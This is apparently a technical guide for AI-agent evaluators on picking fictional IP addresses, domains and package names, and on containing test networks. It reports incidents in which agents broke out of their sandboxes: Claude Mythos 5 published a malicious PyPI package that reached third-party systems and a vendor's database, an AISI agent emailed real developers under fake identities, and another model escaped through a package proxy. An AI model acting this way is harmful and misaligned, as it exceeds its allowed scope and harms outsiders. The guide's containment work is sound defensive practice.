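An invented IP address can belong to someone, just as an invented name can, but the IETF has reserved several blocks of addresses that no registry will assign. Targeting most of these blocks poses no risk to outsiders, but the most familiar ones are also in use on almost every office network, probably including the evaluator's.

In address blocks such as 10.0.0.0/8, the number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, starting from the first. That block contains about 16.8 million addresses, and 192.0.2.0/24 contains 256.

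### The reserved blocks

IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009) is the official list of special-purpose IPv4 blocks. It records whether routers may forward packets addressed to each block, and whether those packets may go beyond a particular organisation's network, which IANA calls "globally reachable". A fictional target usually needs a block that routers may forward but that isn't globally reachable. Packets can then move between the scenario's networks, and outside operators have a reason to discard any that leave those networks. The IETF's *Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* covers the equivalent entries for IPv6.

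| Block | Purpose | May routers forward it? | Globally reachable? | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private networks | Yes | No | Good for internal machines |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Benchmarking network equipment | Yes | No | Good for "internet-facing" machines |
| 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 203.0.113.0/24 | Documentation | No | No | Only in text |
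| 100.64.0.0/10 | Links between internet providers and customers' routers | Yes | No | Poor |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local: machines on the same network link | No | No | Unsuitable |
| 127.0.0.0/8 | Loopback: the computer itself | No | No | Unsuitable |
| fc00::/7 (IPv6) | Private networks | Yes | No | Good for internal machines |
| 2001:2::/48 (IPv6) | Benchmarking network equipment | Yes | No | Good for "internet-facing" machines |
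| 2001:db8::/32, 3fff::/20 (IPv6) | Documentation | No | No | Only in text |

These are rules for network operators, and nothing in a packet enforces them. Huston and Michaelson's *Traffic in Network 1.0.0.0/8* explains that a packet sent to an unannounced block, one that no network has told the others it can deliver to, follows default routes until it reaches a router without one, which discards it. A leaked packet for a reserved address should end the same way, but it may cross the networks of the evaluator's office and internet provider first.

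The benchmarking block suits a fictional company's public website because its addresses don't look like those of an office network. Engineers use the block to measure how much traffic a router can handle. Bradner, Dubray and colleagues (2012), in *Applicability Statement for RFC 2544*, quote the original reason for setting it aside: to reduce conflicts if someone accidentally connected a testing device to the internet. They also forbid connecting the test setup to any device that might forward its traffic into a working network. Evaluators who borrow the block should follow that rule too, even though it wasn't written for agent evaluations.

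The addresses around a target in the benchmarking block are also harmless to scan. When one of Anthropic's models lost its target and scanned the surrounding addresses, it found machines that belonged to third parties. The benchmarking block contains 131,072 addresses, so a similar scan around a target in the middle would find only the evaluator's machines or nothing.

Documentation addresses work less well for live machines. Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda (2010), in *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*, ask operators to filter all three IPv4 blocks and state that they are "not for local use". A written example can put a server at 192.0.2.25, but equipment that follows the standard may drop packets from a real server at that address. The IETF's *Expanding the IPv6 Documentation Space* sets a stricter rule for the newest IPv6 block, banning its use for actual traffic. These addresses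 suit machines that exist only in a scenario's documents, such as a retired backup server mentioned in an old email.

An address that often appears in examples isn't necessarily reserved. Writers used 128.66.0.0/16 in examples for years, but Arkko and colleagues point out that it was never reserved and that registries can assign it like any other block.

Addresses in the shared block, 100.64.0.0/10, can clash with those of real machines, although the block looks like extra private space. *IANA-Reserved IPv4 Prefix for Shared Address Space* (Weil, Kuarsingh and colleagues, 2012) reserved it for internet providers that put many customers behind one public address. Other services now use it too, including Tailscale, a private-network product that gives its users' machines addresses from this block. If an evaluator manages a test through such a service, a fictional target in the block could have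 the same address as a colleague's laptop.

### Private addresses are not unique

*Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) sets out the three private IPv4 blocks so that organisations can number their internal machines without asking a registry. But a private address is unique only within one organisation or a group of organisations that coordinate, so 10.0.0.5 can be a printer in one office, a payroll server in another and a fictional database in a test.

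A collision between two of these machines doesn't require the internet. Suppose the fictional database and the evaluator's real payroll server both have the address 10.0.0.5. An engineer connects the test network to the office through an encrypted tunnel so that staff can collect logs:

1. The test network's router has a route for 10.0.0.0/24 that leads to the fictional database. The tunnel adds a route for 10.0.0.0/8 that leads to the office.
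2. Both routes match 10.0.0.5. The router uses the more specific one, the /24, and the agent reaches the fictional database.
3. The evaluation software shuts down the database's network, and the /24 route disappears.
4. The agent tries 10.0.0.5 again. Only the tunnel's route matches now, so the agent starts attacking the real payroll server.

A firewall between the evaluator and the internet wouldn't stop this, because the packets never reach it. A reserved name doesn't help either, since db.payroll.test resolves to 10.0.0.5 before and after the change.

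No published incident happened exactly this way, but in two of Anthropic's incidents an agent could no longer reach its target, once because of a shutdown and once because of an address conflict.

Default settings make overlapping addresses more likely. Amazon's cloud gives each new account a network that uses 172.31.0.0/16, and Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, starts with 172.17.0.0/16. If an evaluator accepts the same default on two networks and then connects them, their addresses overlap. Two connected copies of one scenario also overlap, and an agent in one copy could end up attacking the other's machines.

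Rekhter and colleagues recommend choosing sub-blocks at random. The 10.0.0.0/8 block contains 65,536 blocks of 256 addresses. If the office uses 256 of those blocks, a randomly chosen one has a 1 in 256 chance of overlapping with them. The evaluator can rule out that overlap by checking a list of the networks it runs, so random choice mainly helps avoid networks that aren't on the list, such as a customer's.

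IPv6 makes accidental matches far less likely. Under RFC 4193, the standard for the private block fc00::/7, each network generates 40 bits of its address prefix at random, so two given networks have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of generating the same value. An evaluator who fills those bits with zeros to save typing loses this protection.

Private addresses also cause trouble in public DNS records. Suppose the evaluator owns example.net and publishes 10.0.0.5 as the address of db.payroll.example.net. If a customer runs the scenario on its own network, an agent that looks up the name through a public resolver will connect to whatever machine the customer has at that address. Rekhter and colleagues advise against showing private addresses to anyone outside the organisation for this reason.

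### The cloud metadata address

The large cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run a metadata service at the link-local address 169.254.169.254. A program on a rented machine can get the machine's settings from this service. If the machine has permission to act in the customer's cloud account, the program can also get temporary credentials for that account.

Every rented machine queries the same address but receives a response specific to that machine. The provider's infrastructure responds before the request reaches the customer's part of the network, so the request never passes through a firewall at the edge of the test network. An agent with no internet access can therefore still obtain working credentials for the evaluator's real account.

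Real attackers often go after these credentials, so an evaluator may want to include a simulated metadata service in a cloud scenario. For realism, it would have the same address as the real one. If the simulated service isn't running, or if the agent makes the request from a machine that the simulation doesn't cover, the request goes to the real service. The agent can't easily tell the difference, because both return credentials in the same format.

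The simplest protection is to give the test machines no permissions in the cloud account, so that the real service has no credentials to return. Evaluators can also switch the service off on machines that don't need it. Blocking one address may not be enough, because Amazon also offers the service at an IPv6 address in the private range, and Alibaba Cloud runs its own at 100.100.100.200, in the shared block.

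### Borrowing public addresses that look unused

Some networks run out of private addresses, or never use them, and instead use public ones that seem idle, which network engineers call squatting. In *To Squat or not to Squat?*, Aronson (2015) recalls a colleague at a sizable internet provider who wanted to know whether 22.0.0.0/8 or 30.0.0.0/8 was the safer block to squat on. Both belonged to the US Department of Defense, which had announced almost none of either on the public internet.

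On January 20, 2021, an organisation acting for the department began announcing some of the department's unused blocks. *The Mystery of AS8003* (Madory, 2021) reports that the announcements covered 175 million addresses by mid-April. The department told reporters that the project would "assess, evaluate and prevent unauthorized use" of its addresses. The first announcements included parts of 22.0.0.0/8, and 30.0.0.0/8 followed in April, so neither block Aronson's colleague asked about stayed unused.

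Many other networks had squatted on the same blocks, meaning that they used the addresses without being assigned them. For *Who Squats IPv4 Addresses?*, Salamatian, Arnold and colleagues (2023) searched 11.6 billion traceroutes, which record the routers a packet passes on its way to a destination, for addresses from 17 large blocks that their owners had barely announced. They found squatting in more than 60% of the 500 largest networks by number of addresses. In January 2021, they identified 1,254 networks squatting on the department's blocks, 873 of which continued to do so over the next two months.

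In June, the researchers tested what happened to packets sent from inside squatting networks to the borrowed addresses. They got usable results from 410 networks:

- In 307, the packets left the network and headed for the Department of Defense.
- In 57, the packets stayed inside the network.
- In 46, the result depended on where the packet started and which address it was for.

An agent test could fail the same way. If an agent had attacked a fictional target on one of these blocks in 2020 and the packets had leaked, a router would have discarded them, but a year later they would have gone towards the US military. Madory warned companies using the blocks internally that they might be leaking traffic to a party that was actively collecting it.

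Memorable addresses attract the most stray traffic. People often used the addresses that begin with 1 informally before January 2010, when IANA first assigned them to a registry. That registry, APNIC, serves the Asia-Pacific region, and it measured the traffic to the block before giving any addresses out. During six days of routing announcements that February, about 160 megabits per second arrived, about half of it for the 256 addresses in 1.1.1.0/24.

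Huston and Michaelson compared this with a control range that APNIC had not yet allocated. Each /16 (65,536 addresses) in the control range received about 10 kilobits per second, while 1.1.0.0/16 received about 80,000. But 98% of the /24 blocks that begin with 1 received no more than one packet per second on average. The researchers recommended withholding five small blocks, including 1.1.1.0/24, 1.2.3.0/24 and 1.10.10.0/24. Evaluators who make up an address without checking may well choose a similar pattern.

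The traffic had grown by 2018, when the internet company Cloudflare opened a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1. Poinsignon (2018), in *Internet Noise (1.1.1.0/24)*, reports 8 to 13 gigabits per second across 1.1.1.0/24 and 1.0.0.0/24. This traffic included system logs and web-proxy traffic from misconfigured machines that had no relationship with Cloudflare.

Squatting also kept people from reaching the new owner. Strong found in *Fixing reachability to 1.1.1.1, GLOBALLY!* that more than 1,000 of about 10,000 monitoring devices worldwide couldn't use the resolver at 1.1.1.1. In most cases, an internet provider or a customer's router had its own use or route for that address. Some providers fixed this within days by deleting old test settings.

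In June 2024, a Brazilian network announced a route for the single address 1.1.1.1. Some other networks preferred it to Cloudflare's route because it was more specific. *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* (Herdes, Zhang and Ryan) reports that more than 300 networks in 70 countries lost access to Cloudflare's resolver. An evaluator who uses someone else's public address for a fictional target could cause a similar outage if the test network's routes leaked to the internet, even if the agent never attacked anyone.

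### Reverse lookups and AS112

A reverse lookup is a query for the name attached to an IP address. For 10.0.0.5, a resolver looks up 5.0.0.10.in-addr.arpa, which is the address with its four numbers in reverse order, followed by a special domain. The public DNS can't give a useful answer because many networks have their own 10.0.0.5, but misconfigured resolvers send it these queries anyway.

Volunteers run a group of name servers called AS112 to answer reverse lookups for private addresses. The servers reply that the name doesn't exist, so the other reverse DNS servers don't have to handle these lookups. When the IETF created the shared block in 2012, Weil and colleagues banned providers from sending reverse lookups for it to the public DNS, so nobody would have to build another system like AS112.

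Agents can produce many reverse lookups, because network scanners such as Nmap look up a name for each machine they find. If these queries leak from a test, an AS112 operator may see that some network uses a particular private address. This reveals little, and the reply is an error, which doesn't direct the agent to a real machine.

It is more dangerous for the resolver to forward reverse lookups to the evaluator's office resolver, which may reply that 10.0.0.5 is db.example.com, the evaluator's real database. The agent then has a real name for what it believes is its target, and can look for that name elsewhere. The test network's own resolver should therefore answer reverse lookups for every address block in the scenario. It can return fictional names, which also make the network look more complete.

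### An address plan for a fictional company

Suppose a fictional payroll company has a public website, an office network and a database. The agent starts outside the company, on a simulated internet, and has to break in through the website. The evaluator picks the two 10.83 blocks at random and checks that none of its own networks use them.

| Part of the scenario | Block | Machine |
|---|---|---|
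| Simulated internet | 198.18.20.0/24 | The agent's machine, 198.18.20.10 |
| "Internet-facing" site | 198.18.10.0/24 | www.payroll.test, 198.18.10.20 |
| Office network | 10.83.144.0/24 | hr.payroll.test, 10.83.144.30 |
| Database network | 10.83.145.0/24 | db.payroll.test, 10.83.145.5 |
| Retired server in an old email | 192.0.2.0/24 | backup.payroll.invalid, 192.0.2.77 (no such machine) |

The test network's router has one route for each of the four live blocks and a default route that discards everything else. The router delivers a packet for 10.83.145.5 because it matches the database route, but discards a packet for 192.0.2.77 because it matches only the default route.

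Now suppose someone makes a mistake in the route table:

| Mistake | Packet's destination | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The database route is missing | 10.83.145.5 | The router discards the packet, and the agent can't reach its target |
| The database route is missing, and the default route leads to the office | 10.83.145.5 | The packet reaches any office machine that has this address; otherwise it may continue to the internet provider, which should drop it |
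| The website route is missing, and the default route leads to the internet | 198.18.10.20 | An outside router should drop the packet, and no outsider owns the address |
| A tunnel adds a route for 10.0.0.0/8 | 10.0.0.5 | The packet reaches the office, although the fictional database still works |
| A tunnel adds a route for 10.83.145.5 alone | 10.83.145.5 | The packet goes to the office, because this route is more specific than the database route |
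| The four routes are correct, but the default route leads to the internet | A public address that the agent finds or mistypes | The packet reaches the address's real owner |

The last mistake is the most dangerous to outsiders and one of the hardest to notice. Every machine in the scenario responds normally, so an evaluator who tests only the planned addresses will find nothing wrong. Reserved addresses don't help because the agent is no longer using them.

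The evaluator can find this mistake before a run by sending a packet from the agent's machine to an address outside the plan, such as 198.51.100.7, and checking that the test network's own router discarded it. The lack of a reply doesn't show that the router discarded the packet, because no machine should answer at a documentation address even if the packet gets out.

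## How do you name companies, packages, people and accounts that no standard reserves?

The IETF and ICANN could set aside names such as .test and .internal because every public domain name depends on one root zone. Company names have no central register. Each country keeps its own (in the United States, each state does), and two unrelated firms can lawfully share a name. Package registries, code-hosting sites and social networks each decide who gets a name on their own service. Nobody has exclusive rights to a personal name, and almost any plausible one belongs to a real person.

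A few kinds of identifier have safe values. An email address is as safe as the domain after the @ sign, so hr@payroll.example can never belong to anyone. An address at a free email provider may already belong to someone, or the agent may be able to claim it. The North American numbering plan sets aside the phone numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code for fiction, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, publishes similar ranges for television and radio drama. Payment companies publish card numbers that work only in their test systems. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, an organisation can own a scope, which is a prefix under which nobody else can publish. An evaluator with a scope can name any number of fictional packages under it.

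For most other names, the evaluator has to check whether someone owns them. A name that nobody owns can also be dangerous, as one of Anthropic's incidents showed.

### A package that nobody had registered

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag task against a fictional company. By about its 30th action, it had found credentials inside the task that gave it a route to the real internet. It then read what looked like a company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed. Anthropic adds that, according to the document, one of the target's simulated users installed the package periodically.

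Claude planned to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the simulated user to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible. The agent used the public registry, but if the designers did intend this solution, it needed a private one to publish to.

Claude settled on the plan by its 69th action but didn't publish anything until about its 1,400th. A PyPI account requires an email address, and to get one Claude needed a phone number. It first looked for a free phone number service. Then it looked for money to buy a number, by trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. When all that failed, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

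It published three versions of the package. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), lists the package as mlflow-ui and describes it as posing as part of MLflow, a real and popular tool for machine-learning projects. Once installed, it collected the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and probed for databases. It then downloaded and ran more code.

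The package ran on 15 real systems belonging to third parties. Anthropic believes all 15 were scanners, which security vendors use to install new packages in isolation and check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that vendor's live database. Claude had not known the company existed. The session timed out while Claude was preparing another malicious package.

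Anthropic first said that the package was online for roughly an hour. Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public logs for *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, and found that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication, so the exposure was probably shorter. Hakan also counted 19 downloads that day through pip, Python's standard installer. That is compatible with 15 affected systems, since a scanner can download several versions or download a file without running it. The real MLflow package had 778,243 downloads on the same day.

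Other malicious packages have stayed up for longer. PyPI (2026) says that it gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, which can trigger an automatic quarantine. But in an attack on LiteLLM, a package with 15 to 20 million installs a week, the malware stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes before it was quarantined. More than half of that time passed before anyone reported it.

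The attack was possible only because nobody had claimed the name mlflow-ui. If the evaluators had looked it up before the run, they would have found no owner and might have concluded that it was safe. Where anyone can claim a name at no cost, evaluators should trust only names they hold, names under a prefix they control, and names that cannot be registered.

User handles carry the same risk. If a scenario document mentions a developer's handle that nobody has registered on a real code-hosting site, an agent can register it and pose as the developer. The agents in AISI's July incident created several GitHub accounts, although one of them had to use Tor to get around some of the site's network restrictions. Domains are somewhat harder to claim because they cost money. Claude failed to obtain money, but an agent that finds working payment details could pay for a domain.

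### Dependency confusion and invented package names

The malware record tags mlflow-ui as a case of dependency confusion, an attack that the security researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry, but their installation software also checks a public one. If an outsider publishes a package there with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, the software may install the outsider's version without warning. This is a name collision between two registries, much like one between a company's DNS and the public DNS.

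Anthropic's case was simpler because the document directed staff to the public registry and there was no private package to replace. But an evaluator can create the usual form of the problem by hosting a fictional package on a registry in the test network while the installer can still reach PyPI. Anyone who publishes a package under that name on PyPI can then run code on the machines of the evaluator and every customer who runs the scenario.

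Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register these names and wait for people to follow the models' advice, which security researchers call slopsquatting. This matters to evaluators because a model they use to write a scenario's documents may include invented package names, and the agent under test may install an invented package on its own initiative.

The first large measurement, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and compared the packages in them with lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Across all the models the figure was 19.7%, with 205,474 distinct invented names, according to *PackMonitor* (2026).

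Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model received the same 39,969 programming questions in April 2026. In November, Churilov looked up every suspicious name on the live registries, using two methods per registry and repeating the lookups at least 12 hours later. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. The only open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others, unlike the open models in the original experiment.

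Smaller models still invent far more package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could retrieve reference material before they answered. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the reported rate to 32.3%.

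The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names. An evaluator who asks one model to write a fictional setup document may therefore get a package name that an attacker has already collected from another model. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

Some invented names are safe because the registry blocks them. When Churilov sent an earlier list to PyPI's security team, the team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names, fewer than half. But the team didn't say which 41, so an evaluator can't use the list to pick a safe name. PyPI already maintains a list of prohibited names, so it could help evaluators by reserving a prefix for tests, much as the IETF reserved .test.

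A reference to a real library can also lead to an unclaimed name. In Python, the name used to import a library can differ from the name of the package that contains it. If a scenario document tells staff to install the library by its import name, the installer looks for a package with that name, which may not exist or may belong to someone else.

### Checking a candidate name

Before using a fictional company's name, an evaluator can check it in six ways:

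1. Look it up as a domain under many TLDs, using RDAP, the protocol through which registries publish registration data, or WHOIS, its predecessor. This finds domains that have an owner but no website. It misses some country TLDs, whose registries publish little.
2. Search the certificate transparency logs, where certificate authorities publicly record the certificates they issue. This can turn up the name in places the evaluator wouldn't think to look, such as a small firm's subdomain on its software supplier's domain. It misses sites without a public certificate. It also misses host names covered by a wildcard certificate, which is valid for every host in a domain.
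3. Search company and trademark registers, at least in the countries where the scenario takes place. This finds businesses that have no website. It misses many sole traders, firms that trade under a different name from their registered one, and every register the evaluator didn't search.
4. Search the web for the name alone, then for the name with the fictional company's industry and city, as an agent might. This finds businesses however they are registered, but search engines leave out many small sites and favour popular ones.
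5. Search package registries and code-hosting sites for packages, organisations and user handles. This misses private projects. A result of "not found" also means that the agent may be able to claim the name.
6. Repeat the earlier checks with similar spellings. This finds names that an agent might accept as a match, but there are too many possible variations to check them all.

A domain lookup usually shows that a name is taken but not who holds it. M3AAWG's *Best Practices for Use of Look-Alike Domains for Security Purposes* (2025), guidance from an industry group that fights online abuse, reports that only 10.8% of records under generic TLDs identify the real registrant. Registrars also refuse about two-thirds of the requests for hidden contact details made through ICANN's system. As a result, an evaluator often can't ask the owner for permission to use a taken name, or tell whether the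 domain is idle or belongs to a working business, so it is easier to choose another name.

Irregular's background check missed a little-known domain, so it may have relied on a web search, which can overlook obscure sites. Registration data doesn't depend on a site's popularity, so a direct lookup would probably have found the domain if the evaluator had checked the right spelling and TLD. But Anthropic describes the real company in one place as sharing the fictional target's name and in another as similarly named. If the spellings differed, a search for the exact name might have failed in every source. Combining the checks helps because each has different gaps, while repeating the same check before every run is likely to miss the same domain again.

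Similar spellings are hard to check because there are so many. Changing, adding or removing one letter of a ten-letter name produces more than 500 variations, even without digits or hyphens. A script can look them all up under the main TLDs, but deciding which ones matter takes judgement. Churilov found that 54 of the 104 shared names were one edit away from a registered package. 81 were within two edits, but a match that loose means little when PyPI and npm together hold about five million names.

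Counting edits also misses some obvious resemblances. Neither test would have matched mlflow-ui with mlflow, because mlflow-ui is three characters longer. Evaluators should remove common additions such as "ui", "app" or "group" from a name and check what remains as well.

A name check is less reliable when its data are outdated. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper relied on lists of registered packages from 2025. When Churilov checked 2,464 of the supposedly invented names on the live registries, 161 (about 6.5%) belonged to packages that had existed before the models mentioned them.

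A package that exists may still not be the one the evaluator has in mind. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality packages with names similar to those of well-known projects. Checking only whether a package exists would have missed them all. The detector caught them with a second test, which weighed ten features of the name and its registry entry.

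### Keywords, caches and people

Checking a company's name doesn't cover everything an agent might search for. AISI's agent searched GitHub for keywords related to the fictional setting before it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It seems to have mistaken the project it found for part of the task (diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

A second coincidence strengthened the agent's mistake. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the project's developer had an email address at a domain that the agent had already seen in its test machine's DNS cache, which stores recent lookups. The agent concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a machine in the simulated network. Searching for the fictional organisation's name would not have revealed the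 problem, because the agent made the link from ordinary keywords and a cached domain.

Evaluators should therefore extract every identifier from a finished scenario, including those in logs, caches, sample data and software settings, and check each one. They should also search code-hosting sites for combinations of the scenario's distinctive words. This can reveal a real project that closely matches the scenario, though it won't catch everything because an agent can always try another combination.

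People's names are a harder problem, because no search can show that a name belongs to nobody. If a scenario names a fictional administrator who maintains the payroll software, an agent with internet access may look for a real person with that name and write to them. AISI's agent used invented identities to email two real developers. An evaluator can lower the risk by giving fictional staff addresses at a reserved domain and leaving out details that point to real websites, such as a past employer or a social media profile. If the story allows it, using a job title instead of a name is safer.

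### Why a clean result doesn't last

A name that passes every check today can still be taken later. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator's scenarios contain 500 names, and each has a 0.5% chance of being newly registered within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 stay free for the year is 0.995^500, or about 0.08. The evaluator has about a 92% chance of at least one collision in that time, and should expect two or three.

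The real rate may be higher for some kinds of name. Of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's models invented, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. At that pace, around 2% would be registered in a year, four times the rate in the example. One of the 25 packages contained malware. But language models tend to suggest these names, so the names may attract more interest than ones an evaluator invents.

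Rechecking before each run shortens the time in which a new owner can go unnoticed. With the same 500 names, the risk depends on how long ago the evaluator last checked:

| Time from the check to the end of the run | Chance that at least one name gains an owner |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% |
| 30 days | 19% |
| 7 days | 4.7% |
| 3 days | 2.0% |
| 1 day | 0.7% |

Irregular usually completes a round of tests in two to three days, so even with a check just before the start, there would be about a 2% chance that a name gains an owner during the round. Over 20 rounds in a year, the chance of this happening at least once is about 34%. The evaluator could recheck every few hours during a run, but an agent can attack a new site within minutes of finding it.

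Rechecking also doesn't help with existing owners that the check can't detect. If the check misses an existing owner for one name in a thousand, a set of 500 names has about a 39% chance of containing at least one missed name from the start. Irregular seems to have made this kind of mistake, since the company attributes it to its first review, not to a domain that appeared later.

Using fewer names reduces both risks. At the same rate, an evaluator with five fictional companies instead of 500 would have about a 2.5% chance of a new collision in a year. Everything else in the scenarios, such as hosts, staff addresses and documents, can go under a reserved domain or one the evaluator owns.

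Keeping names secret may matter less than evaluators might expect. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public from April to November 2026, while similar names stayed private. None of 87 published names gained an owner, compared with two of 101 unpublished ones. This makes it unlikely that publication raised the share of names gaining an owner by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, few people may have seen the list, and the study can't show what would happen to names from a well-known test.

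### Registering the names yourself

An evaluator can remove the uncertainty about a particular name by registering it, which works best for a small number of names. At the average of $51 that Caturegli paid for his domains, registering one domain for each of 500 fictional companies would cost about $25,500, and covering 20 TLDs for each would cost over half a million dollars. Most of these fees recur every year, and the evaluator has to keep paying them for as long as copies of the scenario exist.

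Buying the exact domain also would not have stopped the model in one of Irregular's runs from straying to a site with a similar name.

A registered name may also infringe someone's trademark. Under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, which covers all generic TLDs and some country ones, a trademark owner can ask a panel to take a domain away from its holder. The domain doesn't have to match the trademark exactly, so adding a word may not protect the holder. The holder can argue that its use is legitimate and non-commercial, but this might be hard for a firm that sells evaluations.

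M3AAWG wrote its guidance for security firms that deliberately imitate brands, for example to train employees to recognise fraudulent emails. In one dispute over such training, the panel found bad faith and the trademark owner won. In another, the training company kept its domains, but the panel did not decide whether it had broken national law. An evaluator who invents a company has a better case than either firm, unless the invented name resembles a trademark.

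Several of M3AAWG's recommendations suit evaluators as well:

- Publish real contact details in the registration record, so that anyone who notices strange traffic knows whom to ask.
- Leave out mail records unless the domain has to receive email. In a dispute, a panel can treat the ability to receive mail as use of the domain, even if nobody has sent a message.
- Restrict any website on the domain to the networks that need it.
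- If the name resembles a trademark, consider contacting the trademark's owner. The owner can even hold the domain and point it at the evaluator's name servers.
- When the work ends, take down the website and stop the domain from resolving.

The last step doesn't mean giving up the registration.

M3AAWG also suggests asking whether a look-alike name is necessary. In a study it cites, fewer than 5% of 1.1 million domains used for phishing contained a correctly spelled brand name. If real criminals don't need such names, a fictional company in a test rarely needs one that sounds like a famous firm.

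Reserving a package name is free. The evaluator publishes an empty package with a description that explains its purpose and gives contact details. The package should contain no code, because security scanners will install it within minutes and other people may install it by mistake. But PyPI's rules treat an empty package that only holds a name as squatting, so its administrators may remove it and release the name. If the publishing account's email address is at a domain that the evaluator later lets lapse, the domain's next owner may be able to reset the password and publish whatever they like.

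A placeholder would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing under the exact name in the document, but probably not from trying something else, since it was already preparing another package when its session ended. A local copy of the registry inside the test network, with no route to the real one, protects every name.

Reserving handles is often impractical because many platforms limit how many accounts one person may hold or forbid accounts for invented people. If a scenario needs a developer with a public profile, the evaluator can run a code-hosting site inside the test network, at an address such as code.payroll.test, and create the account there.

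## How should name resolution and routing be set up so that a collision does no harm?

A fictional code-hosting site at code.payroll.test is harmless to outsiders only while the agent's lookups and packets stay inside the test network. The safest setup is a private DNS root, cut off from the public one, and a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic by default. If a name or address turns out to have a real owner, the lookup then fails or the firewall blocks the traffic.

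In this example, example.com stands for a domain that an evaluator invents but a real company owns. Inside the test network, www.example.com has the address 198.18.10.20. The real company's website is at 203.0.113.80.

### Controlling the answers to lookups

Split-horizon DNS gives different answers to the same query depending on where the query comes from. Companies use it to give staff a server's private address and everyone else a public one. In a test network, the evaluator puts a private zone for example.com on the resolver, so a query for a host the evaluator forgot to define, such as hr.example.com, returns an error instead of a public answer. The resolver still forwards queries for all other domains.

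One server can hold both the private and public versions of the DNS records and choose between them by the sender's address. In the BIND name server, the evaluator writes a set of rules, called a view, for each group of addresses. If someone adds a subnet to the scenario but forgets to add it to the private view, its machines may get the public view. A resolver that serves only the test network and has no public view avoids this problem.

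A private root keeps domains outside the scenario from resolving. The evaluator gives the resolver a root zone that replaces the public root servers and delegates only the top-level domains in the scenario. If the scenario needs .com, the private root delegates it to a private zone that contains only example.com and returns an error for any other .com domain. The evaluator also has to remove any forwarding rules, because a leftover rule can send queries to a server that still uses the public root.

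A response policy zone is a list of rules that a resolver applies to its answers. A rule can match the name in a query or the address in an answer, and replace the answer with an error or a different address. Security teams use these lists to block malicious domains, but an evaluator can't list every real domain an agent might try, so the rules should return an error for every name except the permitted ones. Even then, BIND by default finishes the public lookup before it applies some of these rules, so the query still leaves the test network. Response policy zones are most useful for tests that need a few public names.

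The resolver can return the address of a sinkhole, say 198.18.99.1, for every name outside the scenario. The sinkhole is a machine that logs and refuses each connection, so the evaluator can see which outside systems the agent was looking for. But if every name resolves, the agent may conclude that every company it can think of is part of the simulation. The resolver can instead return an error and log the query, which gives the evaluator much of the same information. A sinkhole shouldn't have a 127 address like the one ICANN used for controlled interruption, because the agent would then attack its own machine.

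### Controlling where packets can go

None of these measures stops a packet to an address the agent already has. A firewall with default-deny egress can, because it discards all outbound traffic that no rule permits. The firewall should run on a router or host the agent can't administer, because a successful attack may give the agent control of a scenario machine and its local firewall. It should also be active before the scenario's machines start, since many firewalls let existing connections continue when the rules change. The evaluator can also configure the router without a default route, so that it has nowhere to send packets for outside addresses even if someone turns off the firewall.

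The agent usually needs one outside connection, to a model in the developer's data centre. The evaluator can keep this connection out of the test network by running a control program outside the network, which sends the model's commands to the agent's machine and returns the output. The machine then needs no internet access. If the agent's software has to run inside the test network, the firewall can allow outside traffic only to a relay that passes requests to the model.

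Some tests need more exceptions, which the evaluator puts on an allow-list. A firewall can allow traffic by IP address, but one address at a large hosting service may serve thousands of unrelated sites, and a site's address can change without notice. A rule meant for one site may therefore permit many others or stop working.

An allow-list by name usually needs a proxy that checks the name in each request, and the proxy may also look up the name itself. If the agent's browser requests www.example.com through a proxy that uses the office resolver, the agent can reach the real company even though the test network's private zone is correct. The evaluator should give the proxy the same private records as the test network or make it refuse every name in the scenario.

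### Local copies of outside services

Many tasks need software packages, which a local mirror can supply. The evaluator can fill the mirror in advance and then disconnect it, or use a caching proxy that fetches each package from the public registry on first request. A caching proxy allows dependency confusion, because it also requests fictional packages from the public registry. The agent can also attack the proxy. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) cites an incident, analysed by the software company GitLab, in which a model escaped its sandbox by exploiting a package proxy on the allow-list.

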